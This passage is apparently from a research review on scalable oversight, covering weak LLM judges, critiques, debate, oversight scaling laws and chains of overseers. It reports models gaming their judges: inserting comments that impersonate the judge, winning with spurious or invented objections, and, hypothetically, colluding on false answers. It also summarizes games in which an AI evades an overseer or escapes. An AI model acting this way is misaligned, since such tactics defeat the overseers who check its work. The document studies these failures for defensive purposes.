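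Agreement on fixed answers did not predict which judges would work. The 4B judge had the lowest agreement of the five but succeeded, while a judge more than three times its size failed. To succeed, judges had to learn from gpt-oss-120B's traces as well as reason. Judges trained on traces averaging 43 tokens allowed more reward hacking than those trained on traces of about 200 tokens, and traces of nearly 1,000 tokens gave the best results.

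These judges may have succeeded partly because they had learned the weaknesses of the gold standard, gpt-oss-120B, along with its standards. An answer that exploits a weakness in the smaller judge would then also get a high score from gpt-oss-120B. Some candidates did learn to produce outputs that mislead judges, including gpt-oss-120B, so their high scores don't show that their answers were better.

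## Whether critiques and debate help a weaker judge

A weak judge often accepts a wrong answer because it can't locate the mistake. A more capable model may be able to point it out, and checking one specific claim can be much easier than checking a whole answer.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* gives an example in which the task was to write a program that builds a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The candidate's program treated a request as impossible only if $s$ was less than $n$. A judge working alone traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. When another model reviewed the program first, it objected that the smallest possible sum is $2n-1$, which occurs when every other node hangs directly from the root. With three nodes, the subtree sizes are then 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5, but the program would allow a sum of 3. The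 judge confirmed this and rejected the program.

A critique is an assessment of an answer, such as an objection to it. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it, sometimes after asking questions. In debate, a second model can argue against the first. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018, on the theory that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

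In some experiments, researchers assign each model an answer to defend. In "open" versions, a model argues for the answer it picks as correct. The choice of setup affects comparisons between debate and consultancy, because a consultant with an assigned answer argues for the wrong answer half the time, and no opponent contradicts it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of human judges' mistakes in earlier consultancy experiments to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

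### Hidden information and limited ability

Early successes with debate came mostly from reading tests in which the debaters could see an article and the judge couldn't. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared such tests with tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters could. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides of two-option questions from nine datasets, and four models of equal or lower ability judged the debates.

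When judges couldn't see the article, debate made all of them more accurate than answering alone, except Gemma 7B, the weakest judge. Simply giving the judge the article worked better than debate, so the debaters may have helped mainly by quoting the relevant passages.

On text questions with nothing hidden, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
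| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but the consultants had to argue for assigned answers. The open versions, in which the AI chooses its answer, are more informative about oversight. In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. In open debate, they were much better at noticing when the chosen answer was wrong but somewhat worse at accepting it when it was right. Three rounds of argument were no better than one, and more persuasive debaters improved the judges' accuracy only slightly.

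### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the full study by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, identifies two conditions that could explain such mixed results. A strong model, called the proposer, answered each problem and defended its answer. In debate, a second copy of the same model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. Consultancy had no critic. A weaker judge then accepted or rejected the answer. The problems were 976 competitive programming tasks and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out a rule from examples and produce an exact grid.

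The researchers measure judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for correct answers and one for wrong answers. F1 for correct answers is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of accepted answers that are correct and the share of correct answers that are accepted. F1 for wrong answers is the same calculation for rejections. The lenient judge from the first section, which accepted nearly everything, has an F1 of 95% for correct answers and 18% for wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 57%. The stricter judge has 94% and 59%, for a macro-F1 of 76%. Unlike balanced accuracy, macro-F1 depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. The researchers kept each proposer's answers the same across formats, so the mix doesn't distort comparisons between formats for the same pair of models.

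The table shows results for the five pairs. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, first for consultancy and then for debate.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solving accuracy | Macro-F1 gain from debate (points) | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 | 88% / 91% |
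| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

Debate helped three of the five judges. Compared with consultancy, it lowered their false acceptance rates by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while they rejected about as many correct answers. The gains for the other two judges were not statistically significant, although the experiment could have missed an improvement of three to five points.

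The first condition is that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In all five pairs, the critic was better at judging than at solving, but debate still failed in two of them. In those two, the critic judged about as well as the judge did alone, so it had little to add.

The second condition is that the judge checks the critic's objection instead of just summarizing it. In one case that Elasky and colleagues describe, gpt-oss-120B correctly objected that a program would fail when its input was zero. The smaller gpt-oss judge wrote in a table of checks that the program had a special rule for zero, which it did not, and dismissed the objection.

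Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The judges that improved scored within three points of their critic's macro-F1, which suggests that debate brings a judge up to the critic's level but not much beyond it.

Removing every speech after the first critique left the three judges' scores about the same and didn't change 94% to 99% of their verdicts. More computation doesn't explain the gains on code either, since giving the judge two independent consultants instead of one made no significant difference for the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's score by 5.6 points.

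Critics can help judges accept correct answers as well as reject wrong ones. After reading a critic's opening statement, Opus 4.5 accepted correct answers 33 percentage points more often than when it saw the answer alone, but it also accepted wrong answers 8.5 points more often. It had been too strict on its own, so it often helped when the critic agreed with the answer.

### What a stronger judge changed

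The researchers also replaced the 35B judge with Qwen3.5 122B, which was as capable as the debaters, and had it judge the same code transcripts. In a separate test, they removed instructions that told the judge to be skeptical and to verify the answer in a prescribed way.

| Judge and prompt | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate |
|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 69.2% | 83.3% |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 77.4% | 84.7% |
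| 122B, original prompt | 80.5% | 83.7% |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 82.0% | 83.9% |

With the stronger judge, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because consultancy scores improved while debate scores barely changed. A simpler prompt halved the smaller judge's original gain. The original prompt's skeptical instructions had made that judge reject too many correct answers when it had no critic, so 7.3 points is a better estimate of how much the critic helped.

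Debate can help more when the critic is much stronger than the judge, provided the judge can still follow the objection. The 4B judge checked less often and made more reasoning errors when it did, so it gained little from a stronger critic.

### People as judges

Studies of this kind usually use weak models as stand-ins for people, who may respond to debate differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each copy argued for the statement it was assigned, and one statement in each pair was true. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

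People picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before a debate, which is below chance, and 57.6% afterward, which is only moderately above it. Consultancy didn't help, with accuracy of 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Combining the votes of several people, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Model judges without an assigned belief often started much higher, which left less room to improve. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so debate misled it on many questions it had answered correctly. Results from weak models could therefore understate how much debate would help people, at least on topics like these.

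### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training study tested whether a critic can prevent reward hacking. Without a critic, the Gemini candidate's accuracy on mathematics peaked at 72.6% and then fell. In the debate version, the same model simultaneously learned to write solutions and to criticize them. The frozen, weaker judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes favored the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

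With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap between the result without a critic and the 77.3% reached with an answer key. More importantly, accuracy stayed near that peak and the judge's verdicts remained about as closely related to the truth, which makes debate much safer to use without an answer key.

Without a critic, the candidate learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. It didn't learn to do this in debate. However, debate training used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. Slower training may explain some of the delay in reward hacking.

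The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won almost every exchange. The researchers then limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run, which also left less space to explain a subtle mistake. Even with the limit, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems as well as point out real gaps. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it got more reward for objecting.

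The researchers also tried debate with the weakened judge, which had no chain of thought. Its verdicts held up worst without a critic, better with one, and best when the solution's writer could also reply to the critique. With replies, final accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the normal judge. The weakened judge was easy to bluff, and critics often invented quotations or arithmetic errors. This may explain why replies helped here but not with the normal judge or in the study by Elasky and colleagues, whose critics were not trained to win.

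Critics that didn't train alongside the candidate didn't help in preliminary runs. In another test, a critic that learned from an answer key became good at classifying solutions itself, but learned only slowly to convince the judge of the right verdict. It seems to have been limited by what the judge would accept, though noisy verdicts may also have slowed its learning.

Kenton and colleagues cite a less encouraging study of training by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training raised accuracy but critics increasingly won with spurious objections. The model had nearly mastered the study's mathematics problems before training, so the researchers limited its reasoning to make the problems harder for it.

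### How success changes with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight fails as the gap grows. They treated it as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to evade it, and gave each model separate ratings for the two roles. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

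$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' replies. The last column of the table gives the predicted success rate against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability, using the best number of oversight steps.

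| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | Helps both, the overseer more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | Helps both, the opponent more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | Helps mainly the overseer | 9.4% |

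Debate looks far better than the other games, but its predicted success rate at this gap is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The debate ratings also come from one set of questions, about common misconceptions. On another set, more able models did not do much better in either role.

In the coding game, more capable opponents won more often because they were better at writing programs that worked. Among hidden flaws that worked, those written by more capable models were no more likely to escape detection.

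### Chains of overseers

One possible way to handle a large gap is to divide it into steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the final model is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating as either overseer or opponent. The table compares two games. In one, the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and in the other it has none.

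| Steps | Gap at each step | Success with the advantage | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 400 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 100 | 27% | 0.03% |

With the advantage, dividing the gap into four steps raises the chance of success from 9% to 33%. Using more than four steps lowers it, because each added step is another chance to fail. Without the advantage, the overseer is more likely to lose than win at every step, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best.

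A chain therefore helps only if the task already favors the overseer, and a two-in-three chance of failure would still be unacceptable for a dangerous system. The calculation also assumes failures at different steps are independent. If each model trains the next, a mistake at one step could carry over to all later ones. The experiments tested only single steps.

### Weak critics and strong learners

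The weaker model can also write the critique and let the stronger one decide how to use it. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that this is less demanding for the weak model than giving a verdict, because a hint such as "check the boundary case" can help even if the critic can't solve the problem.

In the first experiment, a strong model answered a question, a weak model commented on the answer, and the strong model revised it. With a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 improved from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA's science questions. On competition mathematics, Qwen3 8B improved from 71.7% to 75.0% with a critic that solved only 40% of the problems itself.

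The researchers also reused critiques from other attempts at the same question. In this table, a question counts as solved if any of Phi-4's 16 attempts succeeded.

| Critique | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Written for that answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Picked at random from the attempts | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| One that had turned a right answer wrong, where available | 83.3% | 88.0% |

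On IFEval, even the worst critiques produced most of the gain. The strong model probably benefited mainly from a second look at its answer, but the study did not test having the model revise without a critique. On GPQA, the content of the critique mattered more, and bad critiques removed the benefit.

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to give the answers it would have given with a critique, but without seeing one. Phi-4's average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to as much as 68.7%. On science questions, the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The training used only critiques that led to a correct revised answer, so it needed an answer key. The results don't yet show how a weak critic could improve a model on problems that nobody can check.

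### Resolving a disagreement before the judge decides

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the contest between debaters with a joint search for the right answer. Two strong models that disagree identify the point that causes their disagreement, and each may then keep its answer or adopt the other's. They have up to five turns before a weak judge decides.

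The tests used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was initially right. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always choosing the more accurate model's first answer | 64.6% |

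Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models and questions, but the judge contributed almost nothing. In the cases Jiang and colleagues tallied, the two models nearly always reached agreement, and the judge accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607, so its accuracy was that of their consensus. Trusting the better model would have worked slightly better. Stronger judges did about three points better with debate than with disagreement resolution.

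The method also depends on both models being honest. Two dishonest models could mislead a judge that accepts any consensus by agreeing on a false answer.

### When nobody objects

Honest models can leave a wrong answer unchallenged too. If the critic and the candidate tend to make the same mistakes, the critic may endorse the answers that most need an objection. Jiang and colleagues' test excludes this problem, because one of the two models was right on every question. The models still sometimes settled on the wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap.

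In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the proposer and critic were always the same model. When the critics were wrong, they usually endorsed a wrong answer rather than invented an objection to a right one. Even a judge that confirms every sound objection gets no help with the mistakes its critic misses, and the critic's agreement may lead it to accept some it would have caught alone.

Requiring the critic to object would prevent false endorsements, but a critic that can't see the mistake can only guess where it is. The trained critics in Kenton and colleagues' study rarely conceded late in training, so the judge could learn little from the mere fact of an objection and still had to work out whether it was sound.

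A critic from another developer might notice different mistakes, but Elasky and colleagues didn't test one. Carro and colleagues found some evidence that diversity helps when a panel of judges discusses a debate before deciding. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned right answers more often (16.5%) than wrong ones (8.6%). In panels of different models, which also had varied personas, they abandoned right answers less often (11.1%) than wrong ones (27.8%).

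Theoretical work on debate addresses a related problem, the obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can locate. A method called prover-estimator debate protects against such arguments on average when the problem is stable enough, which roughly means that small errors in judging the parts don't change the answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) introduces a simpler method with worst-case guarantees for the same class of problems. Experiments with weak judges have mostly used problems with known answers. It is unclear how many of the questions that people can't check themselves are stable.
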